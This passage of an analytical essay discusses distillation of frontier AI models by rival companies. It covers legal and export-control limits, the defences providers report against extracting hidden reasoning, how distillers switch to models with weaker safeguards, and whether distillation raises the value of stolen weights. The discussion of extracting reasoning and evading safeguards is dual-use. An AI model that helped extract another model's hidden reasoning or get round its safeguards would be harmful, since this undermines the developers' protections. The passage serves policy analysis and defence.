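Copyright law is poorly suited to stopping distillation. In the United States it protects works by human authors, so an answer written by a model alone may have no copyright to infringe. The student model also doesn't contain the teacher's weights or code. Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner keeps secret, and ordinary answers are available to anyone who pays. The developer has a stronger trade-secret claim over hidden reasoning, especially when someone gets it by deception, but a judgment would still be difficult to enforce abroad.

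AI companies also take a risk if they ask for a law against training on other people's output without permission, because it could easily be used against companies that trained on books and websites.

Current US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because training a student model on so much material takes advanced chips. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. The teacher model's answers are generated on the American provider's chips, and a distiller that needs less trial and error can get more out of its own. Distillation therefore probably makes chip controls less effective, even if it would be more common without them.

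### Detection, identity checks and hidden reasoning

Technical measures have produced better results, at least by the companies' own measurements. Anthropic looks for many accounts sending similar requests, blocks attempts to extract reasoning and can require users it suspects to prove their identity. It also shows summaries in place of Claude's full reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the newest measures reduce the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

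Players need only one cracked copy of a game, but a distiller has to keep extracting traces, so a defence that blocks 95% of attempts is still useful. Getting a million traces then takes about 20 times as many attempts as with no defence, and each attempt is another chance to be caught.

Even so, a 90 to 99% reduction may leave enough exchanges to distill a model. After such a cut, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still collect 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges, and DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples for its R1 experiment. Not every exchange yields a usable trace, but Anthropic says distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic's figures also can't include conversations that resellers record and sell elsewhere.

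Distillers can also move to another provider. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model, which has stronger safeguards against hacking requests, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker. Closing one source does little while others stay open, as with pirate sites, so Anthropic is urging other developers to adopt similar defences.

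Measures aimed at copyists also make the legal product worse for honest customers, as DRM did with music. Anthropic says its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but a service that handles 100 million a day could still block up to 100,000. Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning, arguing that customers pay for it and need to see it because it often contains the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following instructions.

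Providers also lose revenue when they block distillers. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away distillers' traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. At the GPT-5 prices above, each trillion tokens would bring in between $1.25 million and $10 million, depending on the mix of input and output. A film studio gains nothing from a pirate's download, but a distiller pays for access unless the card is stolen, so a provider that cares only about this year's revenue has a reason to tolerate distillation.

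### Does distillation reduce the demand for stolen weights?

A company that can distill a good imitation of a model for a few million dollars has less reason to break into a laboratory. Distillation is also safer, since the likely penalty is a closed account. Unlike API access, it gives the company its own weights, which it can modify and run in private. It therefore meets much of the demand for control that ordinary legal access can't.

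This argument is fairly convincing for rival companies that want a competitive product, but weaker for a state that wants the best model available. A distilled model usually falls short of the original, and nobody can distil a model through an API they can't access. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Theft may be the only way to get a copy of models like these, which include the ones a developer would most want to protect.

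Stolen weights would also make an excellent teacher model for distillation. Whoever holds them can read the probabilities that Hinton's method uses, see all of the model's reasoning and query it without limit, with no account for the provider to close. Distillation can therefore make stolen weights more valuable, as well as being a substitute for them.

If the new defences work, some distillers may give up, some will turn to open-weight models, and a few with the necessary skills may consider stealing the developer's weights instead. There are no public data on how many would do each. A developer that makes distillation much harder should still expect its weights to become a somewhat more attractive target, and secure them accordingly.
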